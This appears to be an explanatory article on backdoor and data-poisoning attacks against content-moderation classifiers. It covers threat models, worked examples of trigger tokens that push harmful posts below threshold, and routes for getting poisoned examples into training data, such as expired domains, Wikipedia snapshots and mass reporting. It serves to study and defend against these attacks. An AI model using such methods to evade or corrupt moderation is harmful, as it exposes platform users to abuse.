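# Black-box backdoor attacks on content-moderation classifiers: what attackers can do and what third-party models risk

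## What is a backdoor in a moderation classifier?

Large platforms receive far more posts than human reviewers could read, so they rely on moderation classifiers, which are models that score a post, image or meme for breaking a content rule. The platform can then remove the content, hide it or send it to a person for review. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in such a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance. The classifier works as the platform expects on ordinary posts, but when a post contains the trigger, it returns the attacker's chosen answer, called the target label, which in moderation is usually "allowed". Backdoors appeal to attackers because one trigger can get many different harmful posts past the same classifier.

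### Where the classifier sits

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes the usual path of a post, based on talks with six companies, including Facebook and YouTube. Automated systems first use hashes, fixed-length values that summarise a file, to compare the upload with databases of known forbidden material. Cryptographic hash matching finds exact copies, and perceptual hashing finds similar ones. A match blocks publication, and anything else typically goes live within seconds. A classifier may flag the post after publication, or before it on some services, and users may report it once it is live. Flagged and reported posts go to human moderators, unless the system removes them automatically. Users can typically appeal a removal.

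Hash matching only catches material that someone has already catalogued, so the classifier or a report has to catch new harmful content. Ofcom points out that human moderators commonly see only content that the classifier or a report has flagged. When the classifier wrongly allows a post, the mistake can easily go unnoticed because the classifier's decision doesn't send the post to a moderator. A wrongly removed post may still reach one if the user appeals.

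It is hard to say how much of the gap user reports would fill. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, the company's technology finds over 90% of the content Meta acts on before anyone reports it, for most kinds of violation. That figure excludes violations that both the technology and users missed. Meta also lets its technology resolve some user reports without human review, and the post can be left up as a result. If a backdoored classifier handled such a report, the trigger would work again.

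### From labelled posts to a decision

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a moderation classifier. The team defined five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories. Outside annotators labelled examples by those definitions, and internal auditors checked samples of the labels. The team then took a GPT model already trained on a large body of general text and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the smaller labelled set. The resulting classifier gives a separate score for each category and subcategory.

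The examples came from public datasets, text generated by other models, and OpenAI's own traffic. Harmful material is rare in real traffic, with self-harm appearing in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts. Labelling prompts at random would waste most of the annotators' time, so OpenAI used the current version of the model to help choose what they labelled next. Some prompts were chosen at random, some because they scored high, and some because they scored near 0.5, where the model was least certain. This raised the share of unwanted examples by up to 22 times. However, this selection method would tend to leave a backdoor in place. If a trigger pushed a harmful post's score down to 0.05, the post would look neither harmful nor uncertain, so only the random sample could bring it to an annotator.

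A score affects a post only after the platform compares it with a threshold. OpenAI's current moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag along with category scores between 0 and 1, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes the same separation, in which one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and another system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to reviewers.

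Operators set the threshold according to their preferences and their tolerance for errors. An older guide to Coral, comment software for news sites, gives a default of 0.8. The GitHub advice for Detoxify, a freely downloadable toxicity classifier, is to start at 0.7 and adjust. Platforms also change their thresholds. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's announcement that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". A higher threshold leaves up more innocent posts and more harmful ones. It also makes a backdoor easier to build, because the trigger only has to lower a harmful post's score to below the threshold.

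### Who supplies the model, and in what form

Several parties shape such a system, and one company may fill more than one of the roles. The platform runs the service and sets the thresholds. The model supplier trains, alters or distributes the model. Data suppliers provide examples, labellers decide which rule (if any) each example breaks, and posting users write the posts, some of which later become training data. All of these roles turn up in practice. The training data for one OpenAI moderation model, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), included material from the public internet, from third-party partners, from users, and from human trainers and researchers. At Meta the reviewers double as labellers: they mark which policy a post violates, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* credits those marks with improving the classifiers.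 Platforms can also buy in both the technology and the human moderators, as the UK's data protection regulator notes in ICO's *What is content moderation and how does it use personal information?*

The platform's control over the model depends on how the supplier delivers it. With a hosted service, the platform sends each post to the supplier's servers and gets scores back. The supplier keeps the model and can change it, so the platform's tests cover only the version that was running at the time. OpenAI, for example, plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

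A platform can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and run its own copy. The copy, including anything the supplier hid in it, stays the same until the platform changes it. The platform may fine-tune the model on its own labelled posts to fit its own rules. A backdoor could then enter during either the supplier's training or the platform's.

### Origins and measures

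In ordinary software, a backdoor might be a secret password that lets an attacker in while the program behaves normally for everyone else. Two groups applied the idea to neural networks in 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a model, or who downloads a ready-made one and adapts it. The attacker may change the training procedure in any way, as long as the model has the architecture the user asked for and passes the user's accuracy check. Gu et al. added trigger images the size of a sticky note to pictures of road signs and changed the labels. The resulting detectors classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs.

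*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers an attacker with much less knowledge and access, who knows neither the model nor its training data and can only add a few examples, as an insider on a data-collection team might. Adding around 50 such examples to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 made the model identify images with the trigger as a chosen person more than 90% of the time. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits *BadNets* as the first backdoor poisoning attack and describes Chen and colleagues' work as concurrent. It lists toxic comment detection among the language tasks that researchers have attacked since.

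Both groups relied on data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. Poisoning is older than backdoors and does not require a trigger. According to NIST, early attacks on spam filters fed them "spam" full of words from legitimate mail, so the filters began to block real messages. Standard performance figures usually reveal this kind of damage. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "triggerless" for other attacks, which typically target one particular input and leave it unaltered when the model is in use. A backdoor works on any suitable input to which the attacker adds the trigger.

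Researchers describe a backdoor with three numbers. The first is the size of the intervention:

poisoning rate = poisoned training examples ÷ all training examples

Chen and colleagues' 50 examples amount to a poisoning rate of about 0.008%. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the same rate can give very different success rates on datasets of different sizes, so comparisons between attacks should also include the number of poisoned examples.

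Next comes the model's performance on inputs without the trigger:

clean accuracy = ordinary test posts classified correctly ÷ all ordinary test posts

Clean accuracy can make a moderation classifier look better than it is. If 0.04% of posts concern self-harm, a model that allows everything is right 99.96% of the time on that category. The test set needs plenty of harmful posts for clean accuracy to be a useful measure.

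The last measure applies to posts with the trigger. For an attacker who wants harmful posts allowed, the test posts should be ones that really do break a rule:

attack success rate = triggered test posts given the target label ÷ all triggered test posts

The classifier would have missed some of those posts even without the trigger. Suppose it misses 100 of 1,000 harmful posts without the trigger and 950 with it. The attack success rate is 95%, but the trigger raises the miss rate by only 85 percentage points.

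### A worked example

The smallest classifier that can hold a backdoor gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Take one with a starting value, or bias, of −1, and a single harmful word with a weight of 3. All other words weigh nothing. The total *s* becomes a probability of harm through the standard logistic formula:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A harmless post scores −1, which gives a probability of 0.27. A post with the harmful word scores −1 + 3 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform allows the first post and flags the second.

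Now suppose an attacker adds examples to the training set. Each contains the harmful word and a rare token that no genuine post uses, and each is labeled "allowed". This is dirty-label poisoning because the labels are wrong; in clean-label poisoning, they would look right to a reviewer. After training, the rare token has a weight of −5. A harmful post that includes it scores −1 + 3 − 5 = −3, so its probability of harm drops to 0.05 and the platform lets it through.

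Ordinary training produces the weight of −5. For each example, the training procedure compares the label (1 for forbidden, 0 for allowed) with the model's current probability and shifts the weight of every word present in proportion to the difference. While the rare token's weight is still zero, a poisoned example has a probability of 0.88 and a label of 0, so it lowers the weights of both the harmful word and the rare token in proportion to 0.88. Each genuine harmful post raises the harmful word's weight in proportion to 0.12, so seven or eight of them offset one poisoned example, and a large training set has plenty. No genuine post contains the rare token, so its weight keeps falling until the model's answers on the poisoned examples match their labels. At −5 the difference is only 0.05, so further training changes the weight very little.

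The weight the token needs also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a post with one harmful word passes the classifier only if the token's weight is below −2, while at 0.8 a weight of −0.7 is enough.

The toy classifier is too simple in one respect, which is that its trigger always subtracts 5 from the score. A post with three harmful words drops from 8 to 3, and the platform still flags it at 0.95. A neural network can learn a trigger that works more like a switch. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their road-sign detector that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

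Classifiers also pick up associations of this kind without an attacker. Markov and colleagues found that their model gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets from academic datasets. An early version also tended to treat the mere mention of "all immigrants" as hate. Only 21 training examples contained that phrase, and 17 of them were hateful.

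### Why ordinary test posts reveal nothing

In the toy classifier, the rare token's weight only affects posts that contain the token, so any other post gets the same score whether the weight is 0 or −5. Testing more posts without the token therefore can't reveal the backdoor. Even if the token appeared by chance in two harmful posts in a test set of 10,000, the two mistakes would lower clean accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

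Real networks share their weights among many patterns, so planting a backdoor can slightly disturb other answers. The disturbance is often too small to reveal the backdoor. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares several attacks, including one that inserts rare words into short sentences labelled by sentiment. The researchers poisoned about 15% of the training set and used it to fine-tune BERT, a widely used language model. The attack success rate was 100%. Clean accuracy was 91.27%, compared with 91.87% for an unpoisoned model, a difference of about 11 sentences in a test set of 1,800. A buyer who had only the finished model would have no unpoisoned version to compare it with, and 91.27% would not look low on its own.

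Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a classifier of handwritten digits. Across 90 versions of the attack, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell, while at most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the attacker's label. They concluded that testing on clean validation data could not detect the attack. In some runs, they had to adjust training settings such as the batch size to make the poisoned training work, which an attacker who only supplies data, like Li and colleagues' attacker, could not do.

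Platforms test classifiers before they use them. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that every new model must meet accuracy benchmarks and that the company compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Such a comparison can expose a weak model, but it can expose a backdoor only if some of the test posts happen to contain the trigger. Searching the model for suspicious words helps only if the search looks for words that move the score in the same direction as the trigger. Markov and colleagues removed words from training examples until the predicted probability of harm fell below 0.8, which shows which words keep the score up. A trigger for "allowed" lowers the score, so a search like theirs would miss it.

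## What can a black-box attacker do?

Since ordinary testing can't reveal a backdoor, a platform also has to consider who could have planted one. Security researchers do this with a threat model, a statement of an attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on image classifiers, contains a threat model that other researchers later applied to moderation. For posts, it looks like this:

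- Goal: harmful posts with the trigger get the answer "allowed", and the classifier stays accurate on everything else.
- Knowledge: the attacker doesn't know the architecture (the layout of the network), the loss (the formula that measures the model's errors during training) or the training schedule.
- During training: the attacker can add or alter some examples and can change nothing else.
- After deployment: the attacker can submit posts, but can't touch the model or interfere with how it runs.

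Li, Li, Wu and colleagues describe this as the minimum a backdoor attacker needs. An attacker with only these abilities is a data poisoner. The researchers also say that the attacker wants a trigger that is hard to notice, a low poisoning rate, and a backdoor that survives common defences.

### Allowing banned posts and removing permitted ones

Attackers usually want to get banned content allowed, but they can also get permitted content removed by choosing "forbidden" as the target label. The training procedure works the same way with either label. Suppose the attacker adds harmless posts to the toy classifier's training data, each containing the rare token and labeled "forbidden". The token then gets a positive weight. If that weight is +5, a harmless post containing the token scores −1 + 5 = 4, which corresponds to a 0.98 probability of harm, and the platform takes it down.

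Once the classifier is running, the two goals require different triggers. An attacker who wants their own harmful post to pass can put any trigger they chose in it. To get other people's posts removed, the attacker needs a trigger those people already use, such as a campaign slogan or a news outlet's logo. This makes the attack much easier to discover, because a common trigger may well turn up in the platform's test posts, and people whose posts disappear can appeal. The attack is still plausible, because classifiers learn such associations even by accident, as OpenAI's early model did with "all immigrants".

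*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the kind of damage they do. Both goals count as integrity violations, in which the attacker makes the model give answers that serve the attacker. If the classifier starts to take down ordinary posts in bulk, the attack becomes an availability breakdown, which disrupts other people's use of the service, as the early attacks on spam filters did.

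### What a poster learns from posting

An attacker who posts on a platform normally sees only whether the post stays up. Suppose the platform removes posts that score above 0.8, and a trigger lowers a post's score from 0.95 to 0.85. The platform still removes the post, so the attacker can't tell that the trigger had any effect. Removal also doesn't reliably show what the classifier decided, because a hash match, a user report or a moderator can bring down a post that the classifier allowed.

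Attackers can learn far more if they know which model the platform uses. A hosted moderation service like OpenAI's returns a score for each category, so an attacker with an account can measure small changes in score that the platform would never reveal. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can download it and inspect its weights, and only the platform's fine-tuning and threshold remain secret. An attacker who appears to the platform to have only query access may therefore have complete access to a nearly identical model.

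### What researchers mean by "black-box"

*Meme Trojan* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which attacks classifiers of hateful memes, calls a backdoor attack "black-box" when the attacker can alter part of the training data but can't control the model's structure, loss or hyperparameters (training settings such as the batch size). *Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same way for models that generate text and images. Its black-box attacker poisons data, while its white-box attacker has access to the training pipeline and releases the altered model to the public as a legitimate one.

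*Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) defines "black-box" much more narrowly. Its attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and can't tamper with training, look inside the model or observe how it answers other people. By that definition, the attackers in *Meme Trojan* aren't black-box.

Vassilev and colleagues define "black-box" by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Gray-box covers everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, or who has data similar to the training data. The taxonomy treats what the attacker can change separately, so a black-box attacker may or may not be able to carry out a poisoning attack.

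By these definitions, the attacker in *Meme Trojan* looks gray-box. Wang and colleagues refine their trigger by training a separate network on 10% of the training examples from their three datasets, or about 1,950 memes. An outsider would need a similar collection, which they could perhaps gather from public pages.

The ambiguity matters in practice when a platform reads that a classifier is "secure against black-box attacks". Keeping the weights secret and limiting the number of queries hinder an attacker who can only query the model, but neither measure protects against poisoned examples already in the training set.

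### Four attackers compared

The table separates the abilities that "black-box" lumps together. Its last column gives the nearest of the six capabilities in the NIST taxonomy.

| Ability | Data poisoner | Query-only attacker | Insider | Model supplier | Nearest term in Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds or alters some examples | None | Some or all, depending on the job | All of its own, none of what the platform adds later | Training data control |
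| Labels | Sometimes | None | Yes, as a labeller or data engineer | All of its own | Label limit, if the attacker can't set them |
| Architecture | No | No | Only on the modelling team | Yes, if the buyer accepts it | Source code control |
| Loss | No | No | Only on the modelling team | Yes | Source code control |
| Weights | No | No, but can read those of an open-weight model | Only with access to the stored model | Yes, until delivery; throughout, for a hosted service | Model control |
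| Queries | Yes, by posting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Query access and testing data control |
| Visible outputs | Whether a post stays up | Whether a post stays up; scores, if the service returns them | Often scores and thresholds | Scores, but not necessarily the platform's decisions | Part of query access |

Insiders vary most in what they can do, because they hold different jobs. A labeller who marks hateful posts as harmless is a data poisoner with control of the labels. An engineer who runs the training can do almost everything a supplier can. Chen and colleagues imagined an insider on a data-collection team, who has similar abilities to the labeller.

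Vassilev and colleagues list capabilities without saying who holds them, so a real attacker may combine several. "Testing data control" means that the attacker can alter the inputs to a finished model, as any user does by editing a post. It doesn't mean control over the platform's own tests. "Label limit" is a restriction that marks clean-label attacks, in which the attacker can't choose the labels. The taxonomy has no separate entries for architecture and loss. Both fit most naturally under source code control, although the examples given for that capability are random number generators and third-party libraries.

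According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. The attacker has to act once before training and again when posting, but different people could take these two steps. Whoever planted the trigger could sell it to others, who would need only an ordinary account to use it. In their taxonomy, an attacker can also plant a backdoor by controlling the source code, particularly when a company outsources its training, or by controlling the model and changing its parameters.

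### A warning about suppliers and a test of a data poisoner

*Meme Trojan* shows how easily these attackers can be confused. Wang and colleagues describe how a hateful meme with a trigger could get past a detector, and write that this underscores the "potential risks associated with using models from third parties". But in the next paragraph, they define an attacker who has no control over the model's structure, loss or hyperparameters, all of which a third-party supplier controls.

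Wang and colleagues test the weaker attacker. They put triggers into 1% of the training memes, with "non-hateful" as the target label, and train the detectors with a public benchmark's default settings. A malicious supplier could adjust those settings, as Gu and colleagues sometimes had to.

The results are still relevant to a buyer, because a supplier can poison its own training data and so do anything a data poisoner can. But the experiments don't measure how much more a supplier could do. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) lists backdoor methods that tamper with the weights directly or change the loss, and *Meme Trojan* tests neither. The first defence Wang and colleagues propose, cleaning the training data, doesn't help a buyer who receives only the finished model.

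Li, Li, Wu and colleagues similarly apply their threat model too broadly, saying the threat arises with third-party training data, training platforms and model APIs (interfaces through which customers send inputs to a hosted model). Only the supplier of training data fits the attacker they describe. The operator of a training platform could change the loss and the model's structure as well as the data.

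The attacker in *Meme Trojan* also has more control over the training data than an ordinary user. Wang and colleagues replace chosen memes in the training set with poisoned versions that carry the label they want. A dataset supplier could do this, but a user can usually only submit new posts and hope that the platform collects them. Even then, the platform's annotators may label the posts correctly. The experiments therefore most directly test what a malicious data supplier can do. Some systems do take labels from users, though, such as the spam flags that *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) gives as an example.

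### Poisoning without a trigger

A data poisoner may not need a trigger. In *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation*, Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who wants particular misogynistic comments to pass moderation. The researchers search the existing training data for "opponents" of a chosen comment, which are examples that push the model towards the wrong answer on it. They then add copies or paraphrases of these examples to the training set.

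One way to find opponents is TracIn, a method from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). It relies on the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss on an example would change if that weight rose slightly. Training on an example moves the weights in the direction that lowers its loss. If the target comment's gradient points the same way, its loss falls too. If the gradient points the opposite way, the target's loss rises. TracIn adds up these effects over copies of the model saved during training:

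influence of *z* on *t* = Σ *η* × (gradient for *z* · gradient for *t*)

Here *z* is the training example, *t* is the target comment with its correct label, *η* is the size of the training step, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. If the total is negative, *z* is an opponent.

In the toy classifier, an opponent could be a training post that reviewers rightly allowed, such as a news report that quotes abuse. For each word in a post, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. A target post containing the harmful word has a probability of 0.88 and a correct label of 1, so its gradient for that word is −0.12. The news report contains the same word and also has a probability of 0.88, but its label is 0, so its gradient is 0.88. If the two posts share no other words, the product of their gradients is 0.88 × (−0.12) = −0.11, and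 the negative product makes the news report an opponent. A second harmful post with the correct label gives (−0.12) × (−0.12) = 0.014, so it takes seven or eight of those to offset one news report. The attacker can add more posts like the news report without using any wrong labels or odd tokens.

Enneifer and colleagues conclude from two datasets that a small fraction of malicious examples is "possibly sufficient" to make a model misjudge a target. The model's performance on other comments hardly changed, and the attack worked across different models.

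An experiment in the opposite direction suggests how much influence opponents have. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), researchers took 40 comments that a BERT toxicity classifier had misjudged and removed opponents of those comments from the training data. Removing 50 opponents corrected a mistake 73% of the time when the researchers chose them with their own variant of TracIn, and 33% of the time with an alternative method, so the attacker's choice of examples matters a great deal. But the model had given all 40 comments probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, which made them relatively easy to change, and a comment that scores 0.99 would presumably be harder. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) raises the same concern about targeted poisoning in general, that average success over randomly chosen targets hides how hard some of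 them are to poison.

TracIn also requires gradients and saved copies of a model, which a data poisoner can't get from the platform under the basic threat model. The attacker could train a stand-in model and use it to choose opponents, and the finding that the attack transfers between models makes this plausible. The attacker would still need to see the training data, or something close to it, which makes this a gray-box attack in NIST's terms.

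It is also not a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues would call it targeted poisoning, and Schwarzschild and colleagues call attacks of this kind "triggerless". Defenders have no trigger to find, but the attacker has to choose the comment before the platform trains the model, and poison the data again for each new comment. This would suit a campaign in which many accounts repeat the same slogan much better than it would suit someone who wants to post new abuse every day.

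### Putting an unpoisoned classifier to another use

A query-only attacker can't plant a backdoor, but Cerreta and Costa argue that such an attacker can use one even if nobody else has planted it. They say classifiers learn information beyond their official task, and an attacker can extract it by changing the inputs in the right way. They call their method "Backdoor-as-a-Service".

The attacker first picks a new task with two possible answers and decides which of the classifier's existing answers will stand for each. A search program then generates masks, which are patterns of changes to the brightness, colour or shape of parts of an image. It applies each mask to a set of images, submits them to the classifier, and measures how well the classifier's answers separate the images into the new task's two groups. It keeps the best masks, combines and varies them, and repeats this for hundreds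 of rounds. The attacker then applies the final mask to every new image.

Cerreta and Costa first made a classifier of handwritten digits tell the letters A and B apart, with "4" standing for A and "8" for B. It classified about 96% of 2,000 letters correctly. They then used FalconsAI, a classifier that separates "not safe for work" (NSFW) images from normal ones, to sort photographs of faces. They ran each task three times and reported each run's results on 500 faces. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

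| Sorting task | Accuracy in three runs | Accuracy when the three masks vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity (black or white) | 0.73, 0.84, 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Age (25 and under, or over 25) | 0.65, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Gender (male or female) | 0.66, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.69 |

The ethnicity result is well above chance, and the other two are modest. Cerreta and Costa give no accuracy for faces without a mask, so it is hard to tell how well the classifier already separated the groups. They ran the ethnicity task 12 times, and the masks always sent white faces to "NSFW", which they think may point to a bias in the training data. But their formula for rating masks, as they write it, rewards "normal" for one group and "NSFW" for the other, so the direction may come from how they set up the search.

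"Backdoor" is a misleading name for this attack. An ordinary backdoor is planted in a classifier and makes it fail at its own job, whereas this attacker plants nothing and gets the classifier to do a different job. The attack doesn't let banned images past moderation. It most closely resembles adversarial reprogramming, which Cerreta and Costa also discuss, in which an attacker finds a change to the inputs that makes a trained model perform a new task. It is also unclear who would want the repurposed classifier, since the attacker needs thousands of labelled faces for the search (Cerreta and Costa used 7,000) and could use them to train an ordinary face classifier instead. Cerreta and Costa reply that the attacker gets to use the victim's computers and shift the blame to the victim.

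The number of queries is another obstacle. Each round tests 32 masks on 800 faces, so 1,000 rounds take about 26 million queries. Cerreta and Costa give a typical total of around ten million. A round took them about 18 seconds on one desktop computer, or roughly 1,400 images a second, which suggests they were running their own copy of the classifier. On a platform that accepted one upload a second, 26 million queries would take almost ten months. The search also uses the classifier's confidence scores, but a platform would normally show only whether the image stayed up.

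It isn't clear that the method works with queries alone. The search uses a saliency map, which marks the pixels that matter most to the classifier's answer, to decide which parts of a mask to vary. For making this map, Cerreta and Costa cite a method by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman that computes the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to each pixel, which requires the weights. Cerreta and Costa don't explain how an attacker without the weights would get the map.

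An attacker who can only query the classifier could map which parts of an image affect the score by changing one small part at a time. At the image size FalconsAI uses, this would take about 50,000 queries per image if done for every pixel, but only 196 for a rough map of 16-by-16-pixel squares. The search could also work without a map, since it gives every region some chance of being changed regardless of what the map shows, but it might then need more rounds. Cerreta and Costa don't report trying either method. Their results show what someone with a copy of the classifier can do, but leave open whether an attacker limited to queries could do the same.

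## How could an outsider's examples enter the training data?

Unlike an attacker who can only query the finished classifier, a data poisoner has to get examples into the training set before the platform trains on it. Most research on poisoning takes this step for granted. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examine whether an attacker could really do it, and cite dozens of papers that assume so and then study the consequences.

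How an outsider's examples could enter a moderation classifier's training data depends on who chooses each example's content and who chooses its label, and few outsiders can choose both.

| Route | Who chooses the content | Who chooses the label | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The curator, from material other people posted | Annotators, or a caption copied from a web page | Annotation; file checks, if the curator provides them |
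| Scraped posts | Users write it, the collector selects it | Annotators | The selection method; annotation |
| Reports and appeals | The user who reports or appeals | The user, or the moderator who decides the case | Limits on each user's influence; the moderator |
| Paid or volunteer labelling | The platform | The labeller | Audits of a sample of labels |
| Automatic retraining | Users write it, software selects it | Software or user feedback | Automated tests |

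### Public datasets

Many classifiers start from datasets that researchers have published. The three that Wang and colleagues used contain memes from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) uses six public collections of hate speech, one of which contains about 100,000 hand-labelled tweets. Ordinary users wrote those tweets, but curators chose which to include and annotators chose the labels. To add an example, an outsider would have had to post the right content at the right time, probably without knowing that anyone was collecting it. Someone who publishes a dataset can put any content under any label.

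Some very large datasets can change after publication because they are only lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label. Everyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images from those addresses. If the owner of a listed domain has let it lapse, someone else can buy it and serve a different image from the same address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the roughly 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought a few lapsed domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

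An attacker who buys domains can't edit the captions, but can choose domains whose images already have useful ones. To test this, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches images with text. Using captions from images marked unsafe, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, classify a particular image as "not safe for work". They succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attack puts mismatched examples into a dataset without changing any labels, though it isn't a backdoor because it uses no trigger. If a moderation dataset consisted of links, an attacker could do the same by putting a hateful meme at an address whose earlier, harmless image the annotators had marked "non-hateful".

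A curator can prevent the swap by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, if the download software checks each image against its hash. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but nearly all third-party download tools ignored them. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the curators of six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended checks. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none.

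Their other attack uses Wikipedia. Editors typically undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia distributes its text to model developers as periodic snapshots, and an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in BERT's original training set. Such poisoned text would reach a general language model before any platform fine-tuned it for moderation. The text has no moderation labels at that stage, so the attack could not rely on mislabeled examples. Carlini and colleagues studied whether an attacker could time such edits, but did not show that the edits would plant a backdoor that survives fine-tuning.

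### Scraped posts

Platforms and researchers also collect posts directly. Ali and colleagues drew 76,378 random posts from a public stream of about 1% of Twitter, on 100 dates in 2021 and 2022. Random sampling makes poisoning difficult, because an attacker who wants to supply 1% of the sample has to write about 1% of all posts on the platform. In September 2016, the same kind of stream carried about 3 million tweets a day, so an attacker would have had to write about that many each day.

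OpenAI doesn't rely on random sampling alone. Its method favours posts with high or uncertain scores, so it would be far more likely to select an attacker's hateful post than an average one. But an annotator would then probably label the post as hateful, which doesn't help an attacker who wants the classifier to associate a trigger with "allowed". A harmless post would get the label "allowed", but the method would rarely select it.

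### Reports, appeals and labellers

Outsiders come closest to choosing labels when a system learns from user feedback. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how spammers tried to retrain Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers could supply both the messages and, through accounts they controlled, the labels. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts worked. The spammers were targeting the general boundary between spam and legitimate mail, and nothing in the account suggests that they used a trigger.

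Email providers have some reason to trust recipients about what counts as spam, but a platform has much less reason to trust users about what counts as hate speech, because the platform wrote the rule. If a user reports a post or appeals its removal, a moderator's decision can become the label, and the user only gets the post reviewed. This still helps an attacker get around the selection problem, but the attacker has to find a post that the moderator will judge in the desired way.

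Attackers can also use feedback against other people's content. Bursztein reports that in 2017 a group from the anonymous forum 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings to lower its ranking in app stores. Mass reporting could similarly poison a moderation classifier if a platform treated many reports as proof that a post broke a rule.

Unlike users who post, paid and volunteer labellers control the labels but not the content, so a dishonest labeller can mark a hateful post "allowed" but can't add a trigger to it. The labeller could work with a poster who adds the trigger, but the platform would have to assign that person's posts to that labeller. An audit might catch the false labels, depending on how many labels the auditors check.

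### Automatic retraining

Abuse changes over time, so a classifier trained on old posts becomes less accurate. When Ali and colleagues tested an older set of hate-speech models on newer posts, accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. Platforms so have a reason to retrain often, but human labelling is slow. If software selects and labels the new examples, an outsider's post can influence the classifier without anyone reading it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that an attacker could poison a safety classifier through its automatic retraining, even without controlling the labels.

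People can review what enters the system without labelling every post. To keep a list of hateful words up to date, Ali and colleagues used software to find words that people use in similar ways to known slurs. They checked every suggestion by hand and rejected 36% of them as harmless or irrelevant. A fully automatic version would have added those words to the list.

### Working around the label

A user can write a post, but the platform decides whether it counts as hateful. Each kind of poisoning deals with this obstacle differently, and we can compare them using the toy classifier from earlier. With a threshold of 0.5, that classifier lets through a harmful post containing the rare token once the token's weight falls below −2.

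In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds harmful posts that contain the token and are labeled "allowed". Each post lowers the token's weight by an amount proportional to 0.88 at first and to 0.5 once the weight has reached −2. The method is efficient, but someone has to assign the wrong label, and any reviewer who reads the post can see that the label is wrong.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can write harmless posts containing the token, and an honest annotator will mark them "allowed". These posts also lower the token's weight, because the model gives a harmless post a 0.27 probability of harm when the target is zero. But the effect fades quickly, because once the token's weight reaches −2, the probability is below 0.05 and there is little left to correct. If the other weights stay fixed, bringing the token's weight down to −2 takes about seven times as much training on clean-label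 examples as on dirty-label ones.

Clean labels may compare even less favourably when the classifier is a neural network. A network can often use a harmless post's other words to give it a near-zero probability of being harmful from the start, so it learns little about the token. Some clean-label attacks choose small changes to each example by predicting how a model trained on it will behave. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, lists MetaPoison as one of these. An attacker would need a stand-in model to make such predictions about a platform's classifier. The attack on misogyny classifiers described earlier also uses correct labels, but has no trigger.

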